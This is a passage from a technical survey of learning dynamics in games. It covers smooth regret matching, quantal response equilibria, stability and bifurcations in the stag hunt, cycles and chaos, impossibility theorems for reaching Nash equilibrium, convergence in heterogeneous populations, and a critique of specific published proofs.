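| **Hare** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, Stag earns 1 + 9p and Hare earns 5 + 3p. The difference is 6p − 4, so Stag is better only if p is above 2/3. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunters choose Stag, both choose Hare, or each chooses Stag with probability 2/3.

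In every QRE, the two hunters choose Stag equally often. If one chose it less often than the other, that hunter would be facing the more frequent Stag player and so would have more reason to choose Stag, not less. A single equation is therefore enough:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(4 − 6p)))

| λ | QRE near Hare | Middle QRE | QRE near Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.196 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.020 | – | – |
| 1.6 | 0.0017 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
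| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.765 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.719 | 0.997 |

At λ = 1 the hunters choose Stag 2% of the time and earn about 5 each. At λ = 2 they can also settle at a QRE where they earn about 9.7 each.

To see which QREs are stable, suppose that both records are above a solution by a small amount d. Each hunter's softmax response then rises by about sd, where s = 6λp(1 − p), and the records move towards these responses:

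dd/dτ = (s − 1)d

At λ = 2, s is 0.28 at the QRE near Stag, so deviations shrink there, but it is 2.16 at the middle QRE, where they grow. The middle QRE separates records that lead to Stag from records that lead to Hare.

The upper two QREs appear together at λ ≈ 1.56, where both have p ≈ 0.88 and s is exactly 1. Mathematicians call the appearance or disappearance of such a pair a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

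### Slow changes in sensitivity

Suppose both hunters nearly always choose Stag at λ = 3, and λ then falls slowly enough for play to stay near the QRE. The probability of Stag drops gradually to 0.88. When λ falls below 1.56, this QRE disappears and play moves all the way to Hare. Raising λ again does not return play to Stag, because the QRE near Hare exists at every λ and remains stable. A slow rise from λ = 0 also leads to Hare, since play starts at p = 0.5 and never gets above 2/3.

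Smooth regret matching runs on a logarithmic clock, so "slowly enough" can mean an enormous number of rounds. If λ drops from 2 to 1 after 1,000 rounds at the QRE near Stag, the records in the differential equation fall to one half by about round 35,000. If λ drops only to 1.5, the same fall takes millions of times as many rounds as the hunters have already played, because the records move very slowly past where the QRE used to be.

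Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study such changes under the Q-learning equation, which smooth regret matching also follows, up to a rescaling of time. They let players raise their exploration rate, 1/λ, and later reduce it to zero. In a stag hunt, a temporary rise by one player is enough to move both to Hare permanently. The same happens in the game above if one hunter's λ drops from 2 to 0. That hunter chooses at random, and the other chooses Stag only 12% of the time. By the time the first hunter's λ recovers, Hare is the better reply for both.

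Hare wins here because it is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means it earns more against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability, 6.5 compared with 5.5 for Stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is sometimes also the better one. In another of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, the players earn 1 each at one equilibrium and 1.5 and 1.8 at the other, and a period of exploration moves them to the better equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras also studied a potential game with ten actions per player and random payoffs, starting play near each of the 100 pairs of actions. Play first settled at many different local optima, but after exploration rose and fell once, every run ended at the same point, which in this game was the global optimum.

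They prove that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large. The stag hunt shows why. Adding 100 to each hunter's payoff whenever the *other* hunter chooses Stag changes neither hunter's incentives, so all the QREs stay the same. But moving from the Stag equilibrium to the Hare equilibrium at λ = 2 now lowers each hunter's payoff by about 102 instead of 5.

The outcome is harder to predict when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the "battle of the sexes", both want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. The QREs for all combinations of the two players' exploration rates form one connected surface in this game, whereas in the stag hunt the surface has two separate parts. Play in the battle of the sexes can therefore end at either equilibrium, depending on when and how much each player explores.

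### Which equilibrium play selects at a fixed sensitivity

With λ fixed at 2, chance in the first few rounds largely determines whether the hunters settle on Stag or Hare. All regrets start at zero, so both hunters choose Stag in round 1 with probability 1/4. If they do, each chooses it again with probability 98%. If only one does, that hunter almost certainly switches to Hare and the other to Stag. After those switches, each has chosen Stag in one of the two rounds, and each chooses it in round 3 with probability 12%.

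Benaïm and Hirsch prove that play has zero probability of converging to a QRE from which small deviations grow exponentially. They also prove that if every combination of actions can occur, play has positive probability of converging to any stable QRE, however inefficient. So in the stag hunt, learning eliminates the middle QRE but doesn't guarantee convergence to the better of the other two.

Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, extend this to potential games with any number of players and two actions per player. In almost all such games, if λ is high enough, smooth fictitious play converges with probability 1 to a QRE near a *pure* Nash equilibrium.

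Their proof rests on how strongly each player's softmax response reacts to another player's record. For players i and j, this is

λ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ∂²Φ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

where xᵢ is the probability of player i's first action and Φ is the potential. Near a pure equilibrium, xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) shrinks exponentially as λ rises, so the reactions die out and each record simply returns to the QRE. Near a mixed equilibrium, xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) stays away from zero for the players who mix. Φ is linear in each player's own probability, so the matrix of its second derivatives has only zeros on the diagonal and its eigenvalues add up to zero. In almost all potential games none of them is zero, so at least one is positive. Multiplied by a high λ, it outweighs the pull back to equilibrium.

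The condition on λ matters because, in the game where two players each earn 1 for agreeing, play converges to the mixed QRE if λ is below 2. Swenson and Poor's players keep a separate record for each opponent, unlike players who use smooth regret matching. But linearising either rule around a QRE gives the same eigenvalues, so the same QREs are stable under both.

### How cycles arise

In three-player matching pennies, which Jordan introduced in 1993, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. At every λ, the only QRE is for all three to choose heads with probability 1/2. Benaïm and Hirsch's results imply that play under softmax converges to this QRE if λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, the probability of convergence is zero, and the records approach a cycle instead.

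Delayed feedback between the players causes the cycle. Suppose player 1's probability of heads rises and falls in regular waves on the logarithmic clock. Player 1's record follows these waves with a lag and with smaller swings, because it averages over the past. Player 3 responds to that record in the opposite direction, player 2 follows player 3's record, and player 1 follows player 2's. The waves can sustain themselves if the three lags add up to half a cycle, which cancels player 3's reversal. Each record then lags by a sixth of a cycle, and averaging with that lag halves the swings. Softmax multiplies small swings around one half by λ in this game, so the two effects balance at λ = 2. Above 2, the swings grow until they are limited by the fact that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

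With only two players, each record would have to lag by a quarter of a cycle to sustain the cycle. Averaging can't produce a lag that long without reducing the swings to nothing, so two-player matching pennies settles down at every λ.

Each cycle takes more rounds than the last. Just above λ = 2, the round number grows about 38-fold over each cycle, so a cycle that starts in round 100 ends around round 3,800, and the next ends around round 140,000. Time-averaged play never converges either, because the records themselves cycle.

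With more than two players, play can still converge instead of cycling. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that, with softmax responses, play converges in a large class of three-player *coordination* games, in which players become more likely to choose an action the more often the others have chosen it. They conjecture the same for any number of players.

Two players can produce a cycle if they have three actions each. In Shapley's game, player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2's action, while player 2 earns 1 by choosing the next action after player 1's, in the order A, B, C, A. All other payoffs are 0. Uniform play is a QRE at every λ. The record equation linearised at this QRE has a pair of eigenvalues with real part λ/6 − 1, so the QRE is stable below λ = 6 and unstable above it.

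Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, find stable cycles in games with three actions and a single population. In their model, the population's mix of actions continuously moves towards the softmax response to itself. Two players with identical records follow the same equation in logarithmic time. For example, in rock–paper–scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss, uniform play becomes unstable when λ exceeds 6. A Hopf bifurcation occurs when a QRE loses stability in this way and a cycle forms around it. Hommes and Ochea point out that the replicator equation has no stable cycles of this kind with only three actions, so these cycles depend on the softmax response.

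Some mixed equilibria remain stable even when λ is high. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* characterises which equilibria of games with three actions per player are locally stable under smoothed fictitious play when the noise is small, and finds that learning can sometimes justify a mixed equilibrium. In zero-sum games, the QRE attracts play at every finite λ, as the Lyapunov function for these games shows.

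### Chaos

In a chaotic system, play never settles or repeats, and tiny differences between starting points grow until the paths are very different. *Multiple Steady States, Limit Cycles and Chaotic Attractors in Evolutionary Games* describes how chaos can develop in a game with four actions under a weighted version of the logit equation. As a parameter changes, the cycle's period doubles repeatedly until play no longer repeats.

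Chaos also occurs in models close to Q-learning. Galla and Farmer found it in two-player games under experience-weighted attraction, a rule that combines past payoffs with forgetting. Sanders and colleagues later found that chaos becomes more common as the number of players grows, if the players explore little. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) review this work in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*.

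Wherever the Q-learning equation is chaotic, smooth regret matching is chaotic too, but it moves so slowly that players might not notice. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.01 covers ten units of the equation's time in 1,000 rounds. A player using smooth regret matching who has already played 1,000 rounds needs until about round 22 million to cover another ten units.

### Impossibility theorems for Nash equilibrium

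Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no *uncoupled* rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, provided that the change in strategies is a smooth, deterministic function of the current strategies. A rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour may depend on what everyone does and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The result holds even for games with a single Nash equilibrium.

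Consider three players with two actions each and a fully mixed equilibrium. When the others' strategies make player 1 indifferent, any mixture by player 1 could be part of a Nash equilibrium, depending on the others' payoffs. Player 1 doesn't know those payoffs, so the rule has to leave every such mixture unchanged. Near the equilibrium, nothing pulls players back towards their own equilibrium probabilities. The diagonal entries of the linearised system are therefore all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and deviations can't shrink in every direction.

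Smooth regret matching is uncoupled, but this argument does not apply to its convergence to a QRE, because an indifferent softmax player always moves towards equal probabilities. This puts −1 in every diagonal entry of the Jacobian. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some uncoupled rule reaches a QRE in every game. Jordan's game rules out only smooth regret matching with a high λ.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules and consider any rule that determines the next strategies continuously from the current ones, even if it uses every player's payoffs. In the limit, smooth regret matching is such a rule, because its strategy equation depends only on current strategies. They give a game with three actions per player in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, and prove that no such rule can have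 exactly these equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Because the loop has a hole that the space of all strategies lacks, no such rule can draw the whole space continuously onto the loop, and some starting points must lead elsewhere.

Games with a continuum of equilibria are exceptional. Milionis and colleagues show that a suitable rule exists for games without one, which picks a Nash equilibrium and moves straight towards it. This is hardly learning, since someone has to compute the equilibrium first.

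Their result for approximate equilibria covers more games. In a set of games with positive measure, no rule has exactly the ε-approximate Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Positive measure means that a game with random payoffs has some chance of belonging to the set. Their method works for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A rule that always ends at one particular approximate equilibrium doesn't contradict the theorem, because its long-run behaviour leaves out the other approximate equilibria.

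Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, emphasise how much these results depend on the definition of convergence. Suitable rules exist if every path only has to end at some Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that the obstacle is computational, and that no rule whose steps are easy to compute can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game unless there is a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open.

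Random search can avoid some of these obstacles. Milionis and colleagues note that a stochastic uncoupled rule by Hart and Mas-Colell almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria. But randomness is not always enough. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), no simple rule leads to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one when there are three or more players, except in the smallest three-player games. With many players, however, simple rules succeed in all but a small fraction of the games that have a pure Nash equilibrium.

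None of these theorems limits convergence to QREs, and at a low enough λ that convergence is certain.

### Guaranteed convergence at low sensitivity

Suppose the average payoffs of the players' actions are not yet at their QRE values. Let w be the largest error, over all players, in the difference between any two actions' average payoffs. Softmax is steepest at even odds, where its slope is λ/4, so an error of w shifts at most λw/4 of a player's probability from some actions to others.

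Let D be the largest difference between any two payoffs of a player. One opponent's shift changes the expected payoff of each action by at most Dλw/4, and the difference between two actions by at most twice that. With N players, each has N − 1 opponents, so the errors in current payoffs are at most cw, where

c = λD(N − 1)/2

In any finite game, if c is below 1, the softmax response is a *contraction*, which means current payoffs are always closer to their QRE values than the averages are, so the averages keep moving towards those values. On the logarithmic clock, w falls at least as fast as exp(−(1 − c)τ), or 1/t^(1 − c) in rounds. By the same argument, play would move away from any second QRE towards the first, so there can be only one. Since every solution of the equation converges to this QRE, play also converges to it with probability 1, even with random draws.

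For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1, the condition is λ < 2. No weaker condition would work for all such games, because new QREs appear just above λ = 2 in the game where players earn 1 for agreeing. In other games the condition is far stricter than necessary. For example, it requires λ < 2/9 in the stag hunt, which has a single QRE up to λ = 1.56. The game of Milionis and colleagues has payoffs from −2 to 1, so smooth regret matching converges to a single QRE there whenever λ < 2/3, despite the game's loop of Nash equilibria.

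In *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a related learning algorithm that gives players a bonus for entropy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their theorem requires 1/λ to be more than twice the total number of actions of all players. They tested the algorithm in a game with random payoffs and three players, who had three, four and five actions. For this game, the theorem requires λ to be below 1/24, so the best action is at most 4% more likely than the worst. In the tests, play also converged with less noise than the theorem requires, but not when the entropy bonus was zero or negligible.

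The contraction condition becomes stricter with every additional player, because each of them can add to the errors. In a network game, only a player's neighbours matter. Hussain and colleagues prove that the Q-learning equation converges to a unique QRE if, for every player,

λ < 1 / (δ × number of neighbours)

where δ is the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter the payoff of any of the player's actions. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours, so the limit on λ is the same for five players as for five million. If everyone is connected to everyone else, it shrinks as the network grows.

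They also give a condition that takes into account how far the players' interests conflict:

λ < 2 / (σ × largest number of neighbours)

σ is the largest factor by which the sum of the two players' payoff matrices on any edge can stretch a vector. If every edge is a zero-sum game, σ is zero and any finite λ satisfies the condition. For Shapley's game σ is 2, so the condition is λ < 1/2 in a ring and λ < 1/14 when 15 players are all connected. If every edge has the same pair of payoff matrices, a less strict condition applies. For a star of 15 players, including the hub, it raises the bound on λ from 1/14 to about 0.27.

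Hussain and colleagues simulated Q-learning on versions of Shapley's game in rings, stars and fully connected networks of various sizes. The amount of noise needed for convergence stayed the same as rings grew, but rose in proportion to the number of players in fully connected networks. Much less noise was enough in an almost zero-sum game, rock–paper–scissors with slightly altered payoffs for ties.

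### The record of play at any sensitivity

Even if play cycles or becomes chaotic, the long-run average regret of a player with n actions is at most (ln n)/λ. The record of play therefore approaches the set of approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain more than (ln n)/λ on average by committing to one action. Leonardos and Piliouras similarly show that under the Q-learning equation, time-averaged play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with entropy added to the payoffs. If exploration is low, this is also an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game.

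In Jordan's game at λ = 5, for example, play cycles forever, but in the long run no player could gain more than 0.14 per round by always choosing heads or always choosing tails. The players draw their actions independently in each round, but their probabilities rise and fall in a fixed order, so their actions can be correlated when all rounds are pooled.

The regret bound is small only when λ is high, but the contraction argument works only when λ is low. With two players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, convergence is certain in every game only for λ below 2, where the regret bound is no lower than 0.35. Reducing the bound to 0.05 requires a λ of about 14.

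## Large populations of unlike learners, 2022 to 2025

In the convergence results above, each role in the game has one learner. Road traffic and markets have thousands of learners in the same role, with different experience. If they all use smooth regret matching but start with different regrets, they play differently, at least at first, so a model has to track the whole distribution of regrets.

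### One population

In *Modelling the Dynamics of Regret Minimization in Large Agent Populations* (2022), Wang, Mu and colleagues built such a model for infinitely many agents who meet at random to play a symmetric two-player game. The agents use smooth regret matching, but Wang and colleagues call it "Regret-Matching" and credit it to Hart and Mas-Colell, whose own rule has no softmax. The name smooth regret matching dates from 2025, when Hu and colleagues extended the model to networks of populations.

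If an agent's regrets serve as coordinates, one per action, the population is a cloud of points. An agent who plays action j in round t moves with velocity

Vⱼ(a) = [u(a, x̄) − u(j, x̄) − R(a)] / t

in the direction of action a, where x̄ is the population's average strategy. Wang and colleagues add up the arrivals and departures at each position and obtain a partial differential equation for the density of the cloud.

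The printed equation mistakenly omits the increase in density that should occur as the cloud of agents shrinks. The cloud shrinks because the term −R(a) pulls all agents inwards as old regrets fade. With two actions, the omission would make the total probability fall from 1 to 0.01 between t = 1 and t = 10. The missing factor is the same everywhere in the cloud, so rescaling the total to 1 corrects the equation exactly.

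To test the model, Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents who each played 50 random opponents per round, and averaged up to 100 runs. In most of the tests, a cooperator earned 6 against another cooperator and b against a defector, while a defector earned 6 + b against a cooperator and 2 against another defector. Raising b turns this game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and then into a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. The predicted share of cooperators agreed with the simulations across these games.

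At λ = 1, the symmetric QRE has 6% cooperation for b = −1, 34% for b = 2 and 38% for b = 3, compared with 25% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium at b = 3. Wang and colleagues note that play does not settle exactly at the Nash equilibria and attribute this to the constant λ.

They also simulated rock–paper–scissors at λ = 5, and the shares of the three actions oscillated. These oscillations die out because the game is zero-sum. Near uniform play, the shares complete one cycle each time the round number grows about ninefold, and their distance from uniform play falls to about a ninth over each cycle.

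### From one population to a network

Hu and colleagues place a population at each node of a network game. For each population, the density p of regrets follows

∂p/∂t = −∇ · (p v), with v = (r̄ − R) / t

where r̄ is the population's mean instantaneous regret. This is the *continuity equation*, which physicists use for fluids. The symbol ∇ · stands for divergence, the rate at which something flows out of a point. The density at a point therefore changes only because agents move in or out, and the number of agents stays the same.

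Take two agents in one population. According to this equation, both add the same new regret r̄ in each round, so the gap between their average regrets shrinks only because the number of rounds grows. It shrinks like 1/t. Variance measures squared gaps, so

dVar(R)/dt = −2 Var(R)/t

and Var(R) = σ²/t², where σ² is the initial variance. Hu and colleagues call this *vanishing heterogeneity*.

The result depends on how much weight the initial regrets have. In Hu and colleagues' round-by-round formula, an agent's regret after round 1 equals the instantaneous regret from that round, so the initial differences disappear at once. The 1/t² law holds only if the initial regret counts as a round of experience, as it does in the continuous-time version.

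The proof that play converges has four steps:

1. Hu and colleagues define *asymptotically autonomous* equations, which change over time but approach a fixed limit equation.
2. They expand the equation for a population's mean regret around that mean. The expansion adds a term proportional to the variance, which vanishes. On the clock τ = ln t, this leaves the limit equation dR/dτ = r − R.
3. They convert regrets into strategies, and the limit becomes the Q-learning equation.
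4. They take known convergence theorems for Q-learning and use a 1992 theorem by Thieme to carry them over to the original equation.

They conclude that the agents' strategies converge to a unique QRE in weighted zero-sum network games and to a compact, connected set of QREs in weighted potential network games.

### Checking the proof

Agents in the same population don't actually share the same instantaneous regret. Regret subtracts what the agent earned, and agents with different strategies earn different amounts. If yₛ is the neighbours' average play in round s and xₖₛ is agent k's strategy, the agent's average regret after t rounds is

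Rₖ(a) = [Rₖ⁰(a) + Σ u(a, yₛ) − Σ u(xₖₛ, yₛ)] / (t + 1)

where Rₖ⁰(a) is the initial regret, counted as one round. The middle sum is the same for all agents in the population. The last sum varies between agents but not between actions, so it cancels in softmax. Only the initial regrets can make two agents play differently, and their influence shrinks exactly like 1/t. The conclusion about strategies is therefore correct.

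Suppose one agent starts with a regret for cooperating that is 2 higher than its regret for defecting, and another starts with the reverse. At λ = 1, the first agent initially cooperates 88% of the time and the second 12%. After 99 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with b = 2, their probabilities of cooperating differ by about one percentage point.

The stated rate for regrets is slightly too fast. Strategies that differ by an amount proportional to 1/t can make earnings differ by the same order in each round. These differences add up in proportion to ln t, so two agents' regrets can differ by about (ln t)/t instead of 1/t. If agents compute regret from the actions they draw, chance adds a difference of order 1/√t. Neither difference changes the softmax choice probabilities.

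Under regret matching, differences in agents' initial regrets can have a lasting effect on their strategies. Hu and colleagues say otherwise: they claim that agents end up with the same strategy whatever rule they use to turn regrets into choices, and that their first three theorems also cover the original regret matching. But regret matching depends on the *ratios* of positive regrets, which can stay different while the regrets vanish. Suppose two populations play matching pennies. In each, half the agents start with regrets of 0.3 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and the other half start with the reverse. Average play is then even, so both actions earn 0 and every instantaneous regret is 0. All regrets shrink towards 0, but half of the agents choose heads 75% of the time forever and the others 25%. Under softmax, all of them would approach 50%.

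The expansion in the second step is also weak. Hu and colleagues drop all terms beyond the variance, so they prove convergence only for an approximation of the mean regret. Their appendix also squares a first derivative where the expansion requires a second derivative. Neither problem affects the limit, and the expansion isn't needed. Apart from constants that softmax ignores, the distribution of regrets keeps its original shape as it shifts, and its width shrinks like 1/t. Average play is therefore an average of softmax responses over a known distribution. If the initial regrets are bounded, it differs from the softmax response to the mean regret by order 1/t², so the exact equation has the same limit.

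The last step has a gap, because Thieme's theorem applies only to isolated equilibria. Even then, a solution may either converge to one equilibrium or keep returning to several that are linked in a cycle. Weighted zero-sum games have only one QRE, which attracts all solutions of the limit equation and keeps nearby ones close, so a cycle is impossible. In weighted potential games with isolated QREs, the potential plus entropy rises along every path between QREs, which also rules out a cycle. Play then converges to a single QRE, a stronger result than Hu and colleagues state.

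Thieme's 1992 theorem does not apply if the QREs form a continuum, although in that case one would naturally expect convergence to a connected set of QREs. Mischaikow, Smith and Thieme (1995), in *Asymptotically autonomous semiflows*, cover this case by proving that the limit set of a solution to such an equation is *chain recurrent* for the limit equation. This means that from any point in the limit set, one can return to it by following solutions of the limit equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories and Chain Recurrent Flows, with Applications*, prove a similar result that also covers fictitious play.

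In a potential game, the sum of the potential and the entropy rises everywhere except at QREs. This sum is an analytic function, so it takes only finitely many values at QREs. Arbitrarily small jumps can't bring play from one of these values back down to a lower one, so the limit set contains only QREs. The limit set is also connected, as stated in the theorem.

In describing the theorem's scope, Hu and colleagues wrongly say that weighted zero-sum networks include every network whose edges are all weighted zero-sum games. Suppose three populations play Jordan's matching pennies on a triangle, but whenever one population wins or loses against the next, the next receives the opposite payoff at a tenth of the size. If the first population's payoffs have a weight of 1, the second's need a weight of 10 to make the edge between them zero-sum. The next edge then requires a weight of 100 for the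 third population, and the last edge requires 1,000 for the first, so no single set of weights works for all three edges.

No set of weights works for the whole triangle, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In its only QRE, everyone chooses each side half the time. With payoffs averaged over the two neighbours, this QRE is unstable whenever λ is above about 4.4.

### Six simulated games

Hu and colleagues tested their model on six games between two populations of 100 agents each, with 50 runs per setting and λ = 1. The table gives the probability of each population's first action in the Nash equilibria and the QREs. In rock–paper–scissors, the first action is rock.

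| Game | Nash equilibria | QREs at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | 0.429, 0.286 | 0.543, 0.310 |
| Asymmetric matching pennies | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.320, 0.541 |
| Rock–paper–scissors | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | At least one is 0 | 0.337, 0.337 |
| Stag hunt | 1, 1; 0, 0; 0.667, 0.667 | 0.020, 0.020 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1, 1; 0, 0; 0.667, 0.333 | 1.000, 0.993; 0.007, 0.000; 0.631, 0.369 |

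In every game, the average strategies in the simulations approached a QRE, but this is weaker support than the number of runs suggests. In the algorithm as printed, agents compute regret from average mixed strategies, so the only randomness is in their starting regrets. Wang and colleagues used a harder test, in which agents drew actions and met different opponents. Also, at λ = 1 only the battle of the sexes has more than one QRE, so the other five games can't show how different starting points affect which equilibrium agents reach.

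In one battle of the sexes game, the agents began with widely scattered regrets, and by step 14 each population's regrets had gathered at a single value on the plot. Hu and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma and rock–paper–scissors on Watts–Strogatz networks, rings with some links rewired at random. Populations with a larger initial variance took longer to become uniform. The 1/t² law implies that doubling the initial standard deviation doubles the rounds needed to reach a given variance.

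The prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs, the same as those of Wang and colleagues at b = 2:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, 2 | 2, 2 |

The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, although Hu and colleagues say that mutual defection is the only one. It would be the only one in a standard prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always strictly better. Here, a player facing a defector earns 2 whether they cooperate or defect, so defection is only weakly dominant. If the row player defects, the column player can therefore cooperate with any probability at no loss, and defecting remains a best response for the row player. In one of these equilibria, the column player always cooperates and earns 2, while the row player earns 8.

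The mistake doesn't affect the convergence result, since the game still has a single QRE at λ = 1. If both players cooperate with probability p, defecting earns 2p more than cooperating, so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2p))

and p ≈ 0.337. Each player earns about 3.8 there, compared with 2 under mutual defection. The tie explains some of this cooperation, because cooperating costs less the more the other player defects. If mutual defection paid 3 instead of 2, defecting would be strictly better and the QRE would have only 23% cooperation.

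### Earlier work on unlike beliefs

Smooth regret matching makes the same choices as smooth fictitious play when agents see their neighbours' average play, so research on the older rule is relevant to these results. In *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) study finite populations in which agents see only their own matches. With two populations, they prove that all agents in a population come to hold the same beliefs with probability 1. In the corresponding differential equation, the gap between two agents' beliefs shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The long-run behaviour is the same as with one agent per role, so the convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum and potential games also apply.

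Their proof uses stochastic approximation and chain recurrence. It does not require an infinite population or a truncated expansion, and it accounts for randomness in matching. Hu and colleagues mainly add an extension to networks of many populations.

Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023) had already shown part of this in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, where they applied the same method to smooth fictitious play. They found the same quadratic decay of variance and proved convergence to a unique QRE in weighted zero-sum networks. For coordination games, their theorem covers only star-shaped networks, in which each population is linked to a central one, whereas the 2025 theorem covers potential games on any network.

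Agents in a small single population can stay different because none plays against itself, so each faces a slightly different set of opponents. Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that the agents' beliefs converge to each other if the population has more than K + 1 agents, where K is the steepest slope of the softmax response to beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, K is 0.5 at λ = 1, so the 1,000 agents of Wang and colleagues are far more than enough.

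They also simulated a game in which two players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they agree. At λ = 7, K is 3.5, so the theorem requires at least five agents. With three agents, one settled on choosing the first action about 96% of the time, another 4%, and the third 50%. With five or more, the differences shrank but were still noticeable after 10,000 periods.

Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that, with two populations, differences in beliefs vanish even if the agents have different values of λ, although their play still differs. If half of the agents in each population of the prisoner's dilemma have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 2, both groups end up with the same beliefs, but the first cooperates 42% of the time and the second 22%. Fudenberg and Takahashi also show that the average of such responses is itself a smoothed best response. The zero-sum convergence theorem allows general smoothing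 functions, so it still covers average play.

Differences in agents' beliefs can determine where play settles, even if those differences later disappear. Hu, Soh and Piliouras simulated two populations in a stag hunt where Hare earns 1 against Hare and 2 against Stag, while Stag earns 0 against Hare and 4 against Stag. In every case, agents believed on average that the others would choose Stag 30% of the time. Both populations settled on Hare when these beliefs varied little across agents, and on Stag when they varied widely.

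A calculation at λ = 10 shows how this can happen. If all agents expect Stag with probability 30%, they choose it 27% of the time, so their beliefs fall and play moves to Hare. If instead half of them expect Stag with probability 0% and half with probability 60%, the optimists almost always choose Stag and the pessimists almost never do, so about half of all agents choose it. If initial beliefs count as one round, the pessimists also find Stag better after three rounds.

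Hu, Soh and Piliouras conclude that varied beliefs help select the more desirable equilibrium. They describe Hare as risk-dominant in this game, but Stag earns 2 and Hare 1.5 against an opponent who plays each action half the time, so Stag is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. A wide spread of beliefs on both sides of the point of indifference pushes average play towards one half, which favours the risk-dominant action whether or not it is the better one.

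In the stag hunt from the 2025 simulations, where Hare is risk-dominant, the effect reverses. At λ = 5, agents who all believe that the others choose Stag 70% of the time settle on Stag. If half of them believe the figure is 40% and half believe it is 100%, only about half choose Stag at first, and both populations end up at Hare.

The outcome also depends on how firmly agents hold their beliefs. Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated four agents who earn 1 for choosing the same action as their partner and 0 otherwise. Three began with a belief in A worth only one observation. The fourth expected B, and the strength of its belief varied between simulations. When that belief was worth three or four observations, the group settled on A. When it was worth about 15, the group was equally likely to settle on A or B. If everyone could see all matches, the fourth agent's belief had to be worth about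 30 observations to have the same effect.

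## Raising the sensitivity: from quantal response to Nash equilibrium, 2006 to 2026

With a fixed λ, smooth regret matching usually settles away from Nash equilibrium, and a player with n actions can be left with an average regret of up to (ln n)/λ. Both problems shrink as λ rises. A player could therefore start with a low λ, when there is little evidence from past play, and raise it as evidence accumulates. The result depends on how fast λ grows with the number of rounds t.

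### Average play at any speed of growth

How fast λ grows hardly matters for average play. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, study rules under which each player's record moves towards a strategy that earns within ε of the best response to the others' records, with ε going to zero over time. Softmax with a growing λ is such a rule, because it earns at most (ln n)/λ less than a best response. If every player uses such a rule, the records approach Nash equilibria in every potential game, every two-player zero-sum game, and almost all two-player games where one player has only two actions.

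The proof compares the records with a continuous process in which each record moves towards an exact best response. When two actions nearly tie, softmax can be far from the best response. For example, if one action is better by 0.001, a player with λ = 100 chooses it only 52.5% of the time. But this mixture is an exact best response to a slightly different record, under which the two actions tie. As λ grows, the change needed in the record shrinks to zero, so the records follow the continuous process more closely.

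The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and if λ grows slowly, it can take a very long time to have much effect. If λ = ln t, it reaches only 13.8 after a million rounds. The theorem also concerns the records, so players' strategies may keep changing from round to round.

Leslie and Collins avoid this with an *actor–critic* rule, for players who see only their own payoffs. Each player estimates the value of every action and moves their mixed strategy a small step towards the softmax response to these estimates. This makes the strategy itself a running average, and it converges in the same games as the records above. The sensitivity is ρ ln t divided by the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, where ρ is a small constant. It grows slowly enough that players keep trying every action and updating its estimate.

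The rule was tested on a rescaled zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the players choose their first actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Over ten million rounds, the strategies spiralled towards this equilibrium. The test used ρ = 0.1, so even at the end the softmax response gave the better-looking action a probability of only 83%.

Stochastic games add a state that changes with the players' actions. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes a learning rule that, with λ fixed, comes close to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum stochastic games. It notes that the rule could reach an exact equilibrium if 1/λ went to zero at a suitable rate.

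### Regret against any opponent

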